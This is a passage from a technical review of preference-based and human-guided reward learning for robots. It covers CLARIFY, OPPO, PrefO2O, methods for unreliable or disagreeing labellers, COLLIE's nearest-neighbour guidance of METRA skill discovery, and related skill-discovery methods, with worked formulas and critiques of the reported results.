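On its own, this loss could put all similar segments at the same point, and it takes no account of which segment won. The quadrilateral loss adds that information by combining two clear comparisons. If a⁺ beat a⁻ and b⁺ beat b⁻, then

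L_quad = d(a⁺, b⁺) + d(a⁻, b⁻) − d(a⁺, b⁻) − d(b⁺, a⁻)

Minimising this loss draws winners towards winners and losers towards losers, and moves the two groups apart. If the distances are 1, 1, 3 and 2 in that order, the loss is −3. Each training example is a pair of comparisons, so 100 labels give 4,950 examples. CLARIFY shares SARA's assumption that winners of different comparisons are alike, but a mistake does less harm because CLARIFY still fits its reward to the original pairs and uses the latent space only to choose questions.

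To choose which pairs to ask about, the algorithm uses the answers so far to estimate at which distances people usually give a clear answer. It keeps more candidate pairs at those distances, then picks the ones on which its reward models' predictions differ most. When it instead took the pairs most likely to get a clear answer, success at turning a dial fell from 78 to 61 per cent, probably because the questions were too similar.

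Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY offline with a scripted teacher that skips pairs with similar returns. In four tasks, the teacher could answer 47 to 76 per cent of CLARIFY's questions, but 13 to 32 per cent of those from OPRL, which chooses questions by disagreement alone. Averaged across seven Meta-World tasks, agents succeeded 58 per cent of the time with CLARIFY, 46 per cent with OPRL and 87 per cent when trained on the true reward.

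They also ran a test with people, who gave 100 answers per training run about a two-legged walking robot.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a clear answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Agent's return | 421 | 266 |

The people classed more of OPRL's pairs as clear than the script did, so the advantage in clarity is much smaller here. The gain in accuracy is larger and probably matters more. The evidence is encouraging but limited, with three runs per method on one task. Both returns are also far below the 830 an agent reached with the true reward.

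### OPPO: finding the best point

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, do without a reward. In their method, OPPO, an encoder turns each recorded run into a point z, and a policy π(a|s, z) learns to reproduce the run's actions when given that point. Different points therefore produce different behaviour. OPPO then searches for a point z\* that represents the best behaviour, using the loss

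max(d(z\*, z⁺) − d(z\*, z⁻) + m, 0)

where z⁺ is the winner of a comparison, z⁻ the loser and m a margin. If z\* lies 2 from the winner and 2.5 from the loser, and m is 1, the loss is 0.5. Training moves z\* and adjusts the encoder until the winner is closer by at least 1. To act, the agent runs the policy with z\*.

On nine locomotion datasets with scripted labels, the policy scored an average of 80 with z\*, 65 with the latent point for the best recorded run, and 50 with the point for the worst. On eight datasets with human labels, OPPO averaged 92 and Preference Transformer averaged 79. But in the Meta-World tests by Mu and colleagues, OPPO succeeded 6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a plain reward model.

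The locomotion scores may overstate how well OPPO works, since agents can do well on that data even with a poor reward. The large number of labels may also have raised the scores. With a one-legged robot, Kang and colleagues used 50,000 scripted comparisons in the main experiment, and the average score fell from 94 to 84 when they used 500. Another possible weakness is that z\* can end up in a part of the space with no recorded runs nearby, where the policy has had no training.

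### PrefO2O: using old labels on a new task

People may prefer a robot to approach directly and move smoothly whether it is closing a drawer or opening a door. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to carry such preferences over to a new task, so that nobody has to label behaviour on it. The method starts with 100 human comparisons for each of a few source tasks.

An encoder turns each segment into a point, with a separate input layer for each task so that the robots can have different joints and sensors. A second network encodes the difference between the two points in a comparison. It is trained to keep information about which segment was preferred, and to give encoded comparisons from different source tasks similar averages and spreads, so that a comparison's position depends less on its task. The algorithm also fits a reward model to the encoded segments.

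On the new task, the agent starts with this reward model and trains with PEBBLE. The algorithm pairs up segments of the agent's behaviour and matches these new pairs to the old ones by optimal transport, which looks for the correspondence that best preserves the distances within each group. The matched old pairs then vote on a pseudo-label for each new pair. Each pseudo-label has the weight

(winning share of the vote) × exp(−D/D̄)

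where D is the error when the second network tries to reconstruct the new pair, and D̄ is the average error on the old pairs. If 70 per cent of the vote favours segment 1 and the error is average, the weight is 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. A split vote or an unfamiliar pair therefore has less influence on the reward.

In simulated manipulation and walking tasks, PrefO2O beat other ways of transferring preferences and matched or beat PEBBLE trained on error-free scripted labels for the new task. When the source labels came from a different type of robot, performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also moved the policies to a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and picked up and placed an object in six of ten. PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw states and actions, succeeded twice at stacking and once at picking and placing.

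In the ablations, removing the latent space hurt performance most consistently, while removing the pretrained reward model mainly slowed early learning. The approach depends on the tasks having something in common. If no source task contains a hole, the walking robot can't learn from the source labels that holes are bad. Any systematic mistake in those labels could also spread to every new task.

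### Many labellers with one goal

Labellers may agree on the goal and differ only in reliability. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated this with 100 scripted labellers. All judged by the same true reward, but some answered more randomly, some were more short-sighted and some made mistakes up to 20 per cent of the time. In a walking task, PEBBLE's score fell from about 1,000 with perfect labels to about 500 with labels from this group.

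Their remedy is to stop the reward model from reacting strongly to individual labels. An encoder maps each state and action to a probability distribution in a latent space, and training minimises

φ × KL(that distribution ‖ a standard normal distribution) + preference loss

The standard normal distribution never changes, so it serves as a fixed reference when the labels conflict. The penalty has to be surprisingly strong. In a cheetah running task, the return rose from about 200 to 400 and then to nearly 600 as the penalty weight φ went from 1 to 10 to 100.

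The method also combines several reward models and gives each a weight proportional to e^KL. A model whose output stays close to the reference has learned little about that input, so it gets less weight. Three models with divergences of 0, 1 and 2 would get weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The divergence measures how specific a prediction is, and a specific prediction can be wrong. Still, the method restored nearly all of PEBBLE's performance in the walking task and improved it in all six tasks tested.

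Xue and colleagues don't use the labellers' identities. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do, by giving each labeller k a trust value α_k in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(k prefers segment 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k(R̂₁ − R̂₂)))

The trust value works like β in *B-Pref*'s unreliable teacher, except that it can be negative. At 0, the labeller's answers have no effect on the reward. At −1, the model learns from the labels as if they were flipped.

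The trust values are learned together with the reward. For one comparison, the derivative of the loss with respect to α_k is (P − y)(R̂₁ − R̂₂), where y is 1 if the labeller preferred segment 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose α_k is 0 and the reward model scores segment 1 higher by 2. If the labeller agrees, the derivative is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so gradient descent raises α_k. If the labeller disagrees, the derivative is +1 and α_k falls. For a labeller who guesses, these changes cancel on average.

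Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right. The algorithm starts with zero rewards and equal trust, which lets the majority set the direction. In simulations with ten labellers, it found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time when reliable labellers outnumbered those who gave reversed answers. It always failed with one reliable labeller against three reversed ones.

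When one of four labellers gave reversed labels, the method succeeded in about 85 per cent of attempts to sweep an object into a hole. The best competing method succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. The gaps were smaller when the fourth labeller guessed at random. A consistently wrong labeller can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons from five labellers, two reliable and two guessing, the return was 533 when the fifth gave reversed labels and 263 when the fifth also guessed. By 3,000 comparisons, this gap had closed.

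These tests favour the method, because real people rarely get every label backwards unless they have misread the instructions. The competing methods were designed to detect individual bad labels rather than labellers who reverse all of them.

### When people want different things

Suppose that, when speed and comfort conflict, seven passengers in ten want a robotic wheelchair to go fast and three want it to go gently. About 70 per cent of the pooled labels will favour speed. The result would be the same if all ten wanted speed but gave the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of 70 per cent more precise, but if the passengers disagree, it would never produce a reward that suits them all.

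Asking the same person a question twice can distinguish the two cases. If the minority answers are random errors, two answers from the same person will match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. If they reflect taste, the answers will nearly always match. But consistency doesn't prove that a person is right, since someone who has misread the instructions is also consistent.

The trust method can't make this distinction. It may treat a passenger who consistently prefers a gentle ride as a reversed labeller, and so count that passenger's answers as evidence for going faster. Hosseini and colleagues warn that flipping a dissenter's labels can override a legitimate minority view.

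In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead learn several rewards. Their method, PREC, groups people with similar tastes and trains one policy for each group. A separate policy for everyone would need more labels from each person, and a manufacturer might have to validate every policy, which would be a serious burden for devices such as medical exoskeletons.

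PREC first trains an encoder on everyone's recordings, without labels, to predict how the state will change after an action. Labelling errors therefore can't distort the latent space. It then fits a small reward model for each group by repeating two steps:

1. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains their good and bad ratings. If one model gives a person's three ratings probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the products are 0.50 and 0.12, so the person joins the first group.
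2. It refits each group's reward model to its members' ratings. Everyone else's ratings also count a little, which keeps a model from overfitting when its group is small.

The researchers simulated 30 users who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user rated 50 or 100 segments, depending on the robot. With three or five groups and no label errors, PREC did better than a single shared policy, individual policies and the method of Xue and colleagues on four simulated robots. It did so on average satisfaction, on satisfaction among the worst-off 30 per cent of users and on a measure that penalises inequality. PREC still mostly did better when simulated mistakes changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels.

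The encoder and the small weight on outsiders' ratings both helped. On a simulated two-legged robot, removing both cut the satisfaction of the worst-off users from 0.48 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But every user was a script with fixed tastes, and Kim and colleagues have not yet tested PREC with people or physical robots. The designer also has to choose the number of groups, and anyone whose tastes fit none of them gets a policy trained mainly on other people's preferences.

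## Spreading a few labels to all states by nearest neighbours

COLLIE, Luan and colleagues' method for guiding skill discovery, also depends on a latent space, but it trains no separate model to predict labels. It stores the states that people have rated and scores every other state using the ratings of the nearest stored states. With 40 ratings it can score every state the robot might reach, but the scores are accurate only if nearby states deserve similar ratings.

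### Skill discovery and METRA

In skill discovery, the policy π(a|s, z) depends on the state s and on z, a short vector that identifies a skill. The program draws z at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end.

Some early methods rewarded the agent for making its skills easy to tell apart. The walking robot can earn this reward by standing still in a slightly different pose for each skill. Rewarding new states also has a drawback, because a robot with many joints can keep finding new poses without leaving its starting point.

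Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, reward distance instead. A network φ gives each state a position in a latent space, and a step from s to s′ earns

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

which is how far the step moved in the direction z. Training adjusts both φ and the policy to make this large, on the condition that

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1

for any two states one time step apart. Without this limit, φ could raise the reward just by stretching the coordinates. With it, the agent has to reach states that take many steps to get to. For example, if z is (0.6, 0.8), a step of (1, 0) earns 0.6 and a step of (0.6, 0.8) earns 1, the maximum. The steps in between cancel, so an episode's total depends only on where it starts and ends.

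Two states n steps apart can be at most n units apart in the latent space. The latent space has few coordinates, so φ uses them for whatever takes longest to change. With two coordinates, φ encodes a four-legged robot's position on the field and loses most of the detail about its legs.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA learned to move around as both a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. They acknowledge that its skills move in straight lines through the latent space, and that its distance between two states is the same in both directions, although falling into a hole is quicker than climbing out. Robots with many joints remain difficult. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, point out that the space to explore grows exponentially with the number of joints, while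 the range of meaningful skills stays limited.

METRA also has no idea which places are bad. Its robots walk in every direction, including into holes.

### Why closeness in time stands in for similar desirability

Luan and colleagues call a latent space semantically coherent if nearby states usually have the same rating. Formally, for any error rate ε there must be a distance δ such that two states within δ of each other have the same rating with probability at least 1 − ε.

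Raw states that are close together don't always deserve similar ratings. A standing robot and a fallen one at the same spot may differ only in orientation and a few joint angles, so the raw distance between them is small, yet people would rate them very differently. The number of steps between two states is a better measure, because getting up takes many steps, while consecutive states nearly always deserve the same rating. Luan and colleagues therefore use METRA's latent space, which keeps consecutive states close together.

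However, METRA's limit guarantees only that states close in time are close in the latent space, whereas coherence requires states close in the latent space to be alike. A φ that put every state at the same point would satisfy the limit but be useless for spreading labels. The reward for travelling pushes states apart, but with two coordinates it mostly separates them by position, so the fallen robot and the standing one may still end up at almost the same point.

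The tests with a four-legged robot, Ant, can't reveal this problem because their ratings depend only on position. One test does depend on posture, because a cheetah-like robot has to avoid flipping over. Luan and colleagues say they kept METRA's settings, which give this robot 16 separate skills with one coordinate each, so its latent space probably had more room for posture. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* splits a robot's state into parts and runs a suitable skill-discovery algorithm on each. A designer might do the same to give posture its own coordinates.

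### From rated clips to a number for every state

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent trains for 2,000 rounds without labels, each round consisting of eight episodes of 200 steps. A person then rates five 20-step segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2), and rates five more every 1,000 rounds until there are 40 ratings.
2. Every state in a segment gets that segment's rating, which makes 800 rated states.
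3. For a new state s, the program finds the latent distances d₀, d₁ and d₂ to the nearest bad, neutral and good state.
4. It turns the distances into weights with a softmax of their negatives: pₖ = exp(−dₖ) / (exp(−d₀) + exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂)).
5. It averages the three grades with these weights to get the guidance signal, w(s) = 0 × p₀ + 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂.

The table shows two examples.

| | Distances to bad, neutral, good | Weights | w(s) |
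|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a good clip | 3, 1, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.36, 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Close to a bad clip | 0.2, 2, 4 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.18 |

The weights depend only on the differences between the distances. If all three distances in the first row were 50 steps longer, w(s) would still be 1.54, even though the nearest rated state would be more than 50 steps away. The signal therefore doesn't show whether there are ratings nearby.

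The program chooses segments in a way meant to prevent such gaps. It draws 50 candidate segments and gives each state in them the score log(1 + average distance to the five nearest rated states). It then adds up the scores over each segment and shows the person the five segments with the highest totals. But it scores each candidate separately, so all five may show nearly the same behaviour.

### Multiplying the skill reward

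The agent's reward for a step is

w(s) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

In the two examples, a full-length step in the skill's direction would earn 1.54 near the good clip and 0.18 near the bad one.

Luan and colleagues derive this from a version that puts w in the limit instead, so a step from s can cover at most w(s) units. That version enlarges good areas of the latent space and shrinks bad ones, but it makes training unstable because w changes with every batch of labels. They therefore rescale the coordinates to φ/w, which restores the original limit and moves w into the reward.

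They call the two versions nearly equivalent, but the derivation treats w as equal in neighbouring states, and the resulting error grows with distance from the origin. At 100 units from the origin, a 2 per cent change in w creates an error of 2 units, twice the longest possible step. It is therefore better to judge the multiplied reward by its results than by the derivation. The multiplied reward also doesn't fully separate the labels from the latent space, because w still weights the travel term when the program trains φ.

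Suppose one latent unit is a metre, w is 1 on neutral ground and 0.18 in a hole, and a hole 24 metres wide has its centre 20 metres north of the robot. Heading north through the hole loses the robot 24 × 0.82, or about 20 points, compared with crossing neutral ground. Going round the edge loses it less than 4 metres of progress, so the robot goes round.

The signal works less well when the robot can't go around the bad states. In one task, the robot has to stay inside a circle. At the edge, another step outwards earns 0.18 and stopping earns nothing, so the robot does better by leaving. The signal can shrink the reward for moving through bad states, but it is never negative, so it can't turn that reward into a penalty. Farther out, the reward almost disappears. If the nearest bad state is five units closer than the nearest neutral one and no good states are nearby, w is below 0.01, and the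 robot has almost no reason to go on or to come back.

Multiplying by w can also reward an agent for walking in circles. With METRA's reward, a round trip always earns 0. With COLLIE's, ten full steps forward where w is 1.5 earn 15, and ten steps back where w is 0.2 lose 2, so each lap earns 13. Walking straight ahead on neutral ground earns more per step, so this is mainly a risk where the way ahead is bad. Luan and colleagues don't report whether their agents ever walked in circles.

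### The nearest-neighbour error bound

Luan and colleagues prove a limit on how often the grade with the largest weight is wrong. That grade always belongs to the nearest rated state, so the error rate depends on how often a state and its nearest rated neighbour deserve different grades. The proof adapts a 1967 argument by Cover and Hart.

Let η₀, η₁ and η₂ be the probabilities that state s is bad, neutral or good. The best possible guess is the most probable grade, and it is wrong with probability P\* = 1 − max η, which is called the Bayes error. With unlimited labels, the nearest rated state is practically identical to s, so its rating is like a second draw from the same probabilities. The two draws agree with probability η₀² + η₁² + η₂². For a given P\*, this sum is smallest when the two less likely grades share P\* equally, which gives

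error ≤ 1 − (1 − P\*)² − P\*²/2 = 2P\* − 1.5P\*²

With enough data, copying the nearest rating makes less than twice as many errors as the best possible method. If the best method's error rate, called the Bayes error, is 0.1, copying the nearest rating is wrong at most 0.2 − 0.015 = 18.5 per cent of the time.

COLLIE doesn't meet the conditions of the proof, which requires an unlimited number of independently sampled states. The 800 rated states come from 40 clips of consecutive states, so they are closer to 40 independent observations than to 800. Many unrated states will be far from every rated one.

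Some labels are also systematically wrong. The scripted teacher calls a segment bad if any state in it is bad, so one bad state in a 20-step segment can add 19 safe ones to the bad set. More labels won't correct this, because they will contain the same error. It creates a margin of up to 19 steps around each hazard, which may be useful near a hole but could keep the agent out of a narrow passage. Longer segments should widen the margin, yet segments of 20, 40 and 60 steps gave similar results in both tasks tested. The longer segments also supplied two or three times as many labelled states, which may have made up for the extra errors.

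Finally, the proof assumes a fixed latent space, but METRA's keeps changing during training. Two states that are neighbours when a person rates one of them may later be far apart. The bound also covers only which grade comes first, while the reward depends on the value of w.

### Safe coverage compared with other methods

Luan and colleagues measured safe state coverage by dividing the ground into one-unit squares, then adding 1 for each safe square the skills reached and subtracting 1 for each unsafe one. For the cheetah robot, which moves along a line, they used one-unit intervals.

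COLLIE was compared with METRA and with an online version of DoDont, which trains a network to recognise desirable behaviour. DoDont normally learns from expert data, which wasn't available here. The "oracle" is COLLIE with a hand-written signal instead of labels. A scripted teacher gave 40 ratings in most tasks and 100 in the two tasks with camera images, though the published settings would allow only 20 in those two. The table shows averages over five runs.

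| Task | METRA | Online DoDont | COLLIE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the northern quarter | −1,426 | 1,307 | **1,333** | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay in a circle | −1,247 | −428 | **362** | 621 |
| Ant, avoid four holes | **1,179** | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Cheetah, stay on the right | −8 | 83 | **102** | 98 |
| Four-legged robot with camera, northern quarter | −201 | 115 | **128** | 113 |
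| Humanoid with camera, avoid four holes | 22 | 76 | **81** | 75 |

COLLIE clearly beats online DoDont in the circle and cheetah tasks. In the other four, the gaps are smaller than the typical spread between runs. In three tasks COLLIE scores higher than the oracle, which is supposed to be an upper limit, so small differences in this table mean little.

METRA leads in the Ant task with holes because the measure rewards covering a lot of ground. About 75 per cent of the squares METRA reached were safe, compared with 91 per cent for COLLIE. These percentages and the scores imply that METRA reached roughly 1,780 safe squares and 600 unsafe ones, while COLLIE reached about 1,280 safe and 130 unsafe. A designer who wants to keep the robot out of holes would choose COLLIE.

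In the task where the cheetah robot must not flip over, COLLIE scored 216, METRA 187 and the oracle 210. In another task, where a car had to avoid randomly placed hazards, even the oracle scored below zero, and only 37 per cent of the squares it reached were safe. Better labels alone therefore wouldn't have solved that task.

The researchers also tested how useful Ant's skills were without further training. The robot earned points for surviving and moving fast, and lost 20 for every step in a forbidden area. COLLIE's skills averaged 651 points with the holes and 1,054 in the northern quarter, well ahead of METRA and online DoDont. In the paper's own figures for the circle, however, COLLIE's skills averaged −913, while DIAYN, an older method whose robots barely move, averaged 210. This contradicts Luan and colleagues' statement that COLLIE had the highest average in every version.

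An episode lasts 200 steps and surviving earns 1 point per step, so an average of −913 means a typical skill spent more than 50 steps outside the circle. We would expect this if walking out earns more than stopping. COLLIE's best skill in the circle scored 674, compared with 540 for online DoDont, so the repertoire still contained good skills for a designer to pick.

### How many labels it needs, and how clean

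The table shows safe state coverage in two Ant tasks with fewer labels. The first row is METRA, which uses none.

| Labels | Northern quarter | Four holes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,426 | 1,179 |
| 10 | 801 | 766 |
| 20 | 1,036 | 830 |
| 40 | 1,333 | 1,149 |

Ten ratings greatly improve the score when the rule is simple, although results with 10 or 20 ratings varied widely between runs. When there are holes, ten ratings lower the score, probably because each clip rated bad discourages the robot from entering a large area of safe ground until nearby neutral clips correct this.

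The researchers tested noisy labels by randomly assigning neutral or bad ratings to states within 0.5 or 1 unit of the safety boundary. Coverage fell from 1,333 to 1,185 and then 1,084 in the northern quarter, and stayed at about 360 in the circle. This is a mild test, because the circle has a radius of 20 and all ratings away from its edge were still correct. A clip wrongly rated bad in the middle of safe ground would do more damage, because all 20 of its states would count as bad and each would pass that label to the states nearest it. SARA is less vulnerable to such errors because it combines whole sets of segments.

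### Changing the distance, the reward and the questions

When Luan and colleagues replaced closeness in time with raw state distance, coverage fell from 1,333 to 658 in the northern quarter and from 216 to 104 in the task that forbids flipping. They take this as evidence for the coherent latent space, but the change also replaced METRA with LSD, a weaker skill-discovery method that uses raw distance. Without any labels, LSD scored 71 in the no-flipping task and METRA scored 187. Guidance therefore added 33 points with LSD and 29 with METRA, so most of the gap in that task comes from the difference in the skills the two methods discover. In the northern quarter, guidance added more with METRA than with LSD.

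Adding w to the travel reward instead of multiplying by it cut coverage from 1,149 to 354 with the holes and from 1,333 to 1,161 in the northern quarter. When w is added, the robot gets a reward just for standing in a good place. Early in training, when it covers far less than one unit per step, that reward may be larger than any it could get by moving.

The choice of clips mattered most in the circle:

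| How the program chooses clips | Circle | Northern quarter | Four holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from rated states, by raw distance | 330 | **1,333** | **1,149** |
| Far from rated states, by latent distance | **344** | 1,285 | 951 |
| At random | 41 | 1,258 | 634 |
| Where the three weights are most even | −80 | 1,059 | 1,034 |

The first row is COLLIE's own rule. It uses raw distance to choose questions, which is odd for a method built on the idea that raw distance is misleading. Luan and colleagues suspect that the latent space is too undeveloped early in training to be a good basis for choosing them.

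They also blend the signal with a constant at first, so that guidance sets in gradually:

wₑ(s) = (1 − β) × w(s) + β, with β = max(0, 1 − k × e/T)

where e is the current round and T the total, 10,000 for Ant. They chose k = 5 because it did better than no blending, with 1,149 against 992 for the holes and 1,333 against 1,121 for the northern quarter. But at k = 5, β reaches 0 in round 2,000, just when the first labels arrive. Unless the experiments used different settings from those published, blending had no labels to smooth, and the differences are due to chance. If so, averages over five runs can differ by 200 points for no reason, which is also nearly the size of the drop with noisy labels.

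### One test with people

People rated clips in only one experiment, where the task was to stay in a circle. In five runs with 40 human ratings each, coverage averaged 361, compared with 362 for the scripted teacher.

The labellers had read the task description and saw the robot's path drawn in two dimensions, so they only had to check whether a line left a circle. The result shows that people can supply the ratings COLLIE needs when the rule is clear and can be checked by eye. It doesn't show how well the method works for vaguer judgements, such as whether a robot is walking too close to someone, where raters may disagree or change their standards.

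### Unexplored zones behind holes

COLLIE and online DoDont left the ground behind the holes almost unexplored. The oracle did too, so wrong labels can't be the cause. Luan and colleagues attribute this lack of exploration to METRA's reward.

Suppose again that latent coordinates match positions on the ground and that a hole 24 metres wide lies due north of the robot. The skill for going north takes the robot round one side of the hole. Once past it, the robot earns most by continuing due north, so it stays at least 12 metres from the hole's centre line. Skills that point slightly east or west pass the hole on that side and move even farther from the line. No skill therefore visits a strip behind the hole that is as wide as the hole.

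Increasing the number of skill coordinates from two to four didn't help. Luan and colleagues suggest adding a reward for visiting rare states. Another option might be to change the travel reward. *Constrained Skill Discovery* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces METRA's reward for travelling as far as possible with one for matching a given length, and reports much richer coverage for a four-legged robot. Skills of different lengths could stop in places that METRA's skills only pass through, but it is unknown whether any would turn in behind a hole.

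### Other non-parametric rewards

COLLIE's signal is non-parametric, meaning it is computed from stored examples instead of a trained model's weights. Other non-parametric rewards handle distance and uncertainty differently.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, learn from comparisons of whole trajectories. They describe each trajectory by a few features Ψ, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot. A Gaussian process then assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity between two trajectories is

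exp(−θ‖Ψ₁ − Ψ₂‖²)

minus a term that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at 0, which settles the additive constant that comparisons leave open. Without that term and with θ at 1, the similarity is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. A comparison therefore has a strong effect on nearby trajectories and almost none on distant ones, where the estimate stays highly uncertain. COLLIE's signal gives no such warning.

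The method uses this uncertainty to choose pairs of trajectories for which the model's prediction is uncertain but the person is likely to be sure of the answer. If the two trajectories are identical, the person is as uncertain as the model's prediction, so the question scores 0. This avoids the look-alike pairs that selection by disagreement tends to pick.

In one study, ten people each gave different scores to eight targets, and a real robot arm learned to hit a ball towards them. After 15 comparisons, the method predicted 74 per cent of each person's answers to new questions, compared with 62 per cent for both a Gaussian process with random questions and a linear reward with chosen questions. On a nine-point scale, people gave the resulting shots an average rating of 6.9 for the method, 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward. The accuracy figures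 are rough because each person answered only five test questions.

The researchers chose just two features for the golf task, and the amount of computation becomes large as features are added. COLLIE instead learns its coordinates from unlabelled behaviour. A designer could try fitting a Gaussian process to ratings in METRA's latent space, which would combine learned coordinates with a measure of uncertainty.

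Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, need no ratings, only one recording of an expert. They train a model on other recorded behaviour and use it to give each short stretch of behaviour a position z in a latent space. The reward is

−(1/m) × Σ log(1 + ‖z − z_E‖)

summed over the m nearest stretches z_E of the expert's run. At distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, the reward is −0.73. Averaging over several neighbours makes it less sensitive to any single one, and the logarithm keeps it informative far from the expert, with about −3.9 at a distance of 50 and −4.6 at 100. But it only measures resemblance to the expert. If the expert never went near a hole, a fall and a harmless detour at the same distance get the same reward.

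Unlike COLLIE's error bound, Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt's theory covers finite numbers of labels. In *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits* (2023), they assume that people give noisy numerical scores to whole policies. The algorithm fits a reward by kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on complicated functions, and then picks the policy with the highest fitted reward. They prove how quickly the loss from picking the wrong policy shrinks as scores accumulate.

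Their best plan for choosing questions in advance is to cover a limited number of the main ways in which policies can differ, and to ask about each several times to average out the noise. COLLIE's rule always selects clips unlike those already rated, so it rarely collects a second rating of similar behaviour. With only 40 ratings, rating new kinds of clips may well be more useful than checking old answers, but a careless rating then goes uncorrected until someone rates a similar clip.

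## Steering a repertoire of skills with trained models of human judgement

COLLIE scores a state by looking up the nearest rated states. Other methods train a model on people's judgements, then use its output to decide which behaviours the agent should learn. They differ mainly in how they use that output, and the choice matters most when the robot is close to a hazard.

### Looking for variety only in a preferred region

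*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) fits a reward to comparisons in the usual way and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. States that score at least β form the preferred region. A second network divides this region among the skills, and each skill earns reward for reaching its own part.

To find the region, the agent explores with the reward

r̂(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(s|z)

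where ρ(s) is how often it visits state s and q(s|z) is how typical s is of the part that belongs to skill z. It therefore looks for states that people would like, that it has rarely visited, and that fit the current skill.

The threshold β controls how much the skills still vary. In one test, a scripted teacher preferred that a cheetah robot run backwards. The skills covered short distances at a low β and longer ones at a high β, but their speeds varied most at β = 0.5.

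When the researchers divided the region by raw joint positions and velocities, this robot learned nothing relevant. When they divided it using the last hidden layer of the reward model instead, the robot learned to run backwards at different speeds. The reward model had learned from the comparisons which differences between states matter, as well as which states are good.

The method needs only comparisons, but it controls where skills end up, not the route they take. When the researchers tested it again two years later, some skills took unsafe routes to safe places.

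### Adding human judgement to the skill reward

To cover the whole route, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add the learned reward to the reward for travelling:

α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

HaSD takes φ from the raw-distance method LSD. Suppose a step into a hazard earns 0.4 for travel and r̂ is −1. With α at 0.2, the total reward is still 0.2, so the robot may take the step. With α at 0.5, the total is −0.1.

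Nobody knows the right α in advance, and trying each new value would need more labels. A second version therefore gives α to the policy as an input and trains it on five values from 0 to 1, so the user can choose α after training. This works for values between the trained ones but not outside their range.

In the main test, a simulated agent learned skills in a room with four hazards. A controller then combined these skills to reach random goals, without information about the hazards.

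| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no labels | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |

SMERL maximises the learned reward first and adds variety afterwards, so its skills cover less of the room. HaSD nearly halves the safety cost of LSD's skills and reaches almost as many goals, but its skills still enter hazards.

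It also needs many labels. With 40 comparisons, it did no better than LSD. The published settings allow 1,280 comparisons in this room and 2,800 for the simulated robots. Hussonnois and colleagues made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour by looking at still images of the agent's path. They then used a reward model trained on those answers in place of human answers during training, and the results were similar to those with the scripted teacher.

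The scripted teacher also preferred runs that went far from the start, so its labels reflected distance as well as safety. This matters for the car and the two four-legged robots in the study, because LSD's own reward failed to make them explore and HaSD relied mostly on the learned reward.

### Asking what kind of behaviour a clip shows

A designer may want a robot that can run, jump and do backflips. Comparisons between segments suit this goal badly, because a person who sees a good run and a good backflip has no reason to prefer either. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) instead ask people to label a segment as irrelevant or as one of several relevant kinds of behaviour.

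Their method, SRSD, trains a network q to score each step for each kind c. The predicted probability that segment σ shows kind c is

p(c|σ) = exp(Σₜ q(c|sₜ, aₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(Σₜ q(cⱼ|sₜ, aₜ))

This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two segments to several kinds. Part of each skill's vector z specifies the kind f(z) that the skill must perform, so the skills can't all settle on the easiest one. At each step the skill earns

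r_rel = log [exp(q(f(z)|s, a)) / Σⱼ exp(q(cⱼ|s, a))]

The algorithm adds r_rel to a reward for exploring and a reward for making skills distinguishable. The weight of r_rel starts at 0 and rises as labels arrive.

Rewarding single steps raises the credit assignment problem again. Suppose there are three kinds of behaviour (running, backflips and irrelevant), and every step of a 25-step running clip scores 0.1 for running and 0 for the others. The predictor gives an 86 per cent chance that the clip shows running, but for the same movement a running skill receives a reward of −1.03 per step and a backflip skill −1.13, a difference of only 0.1.

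#### How labels scale with the number of kinds

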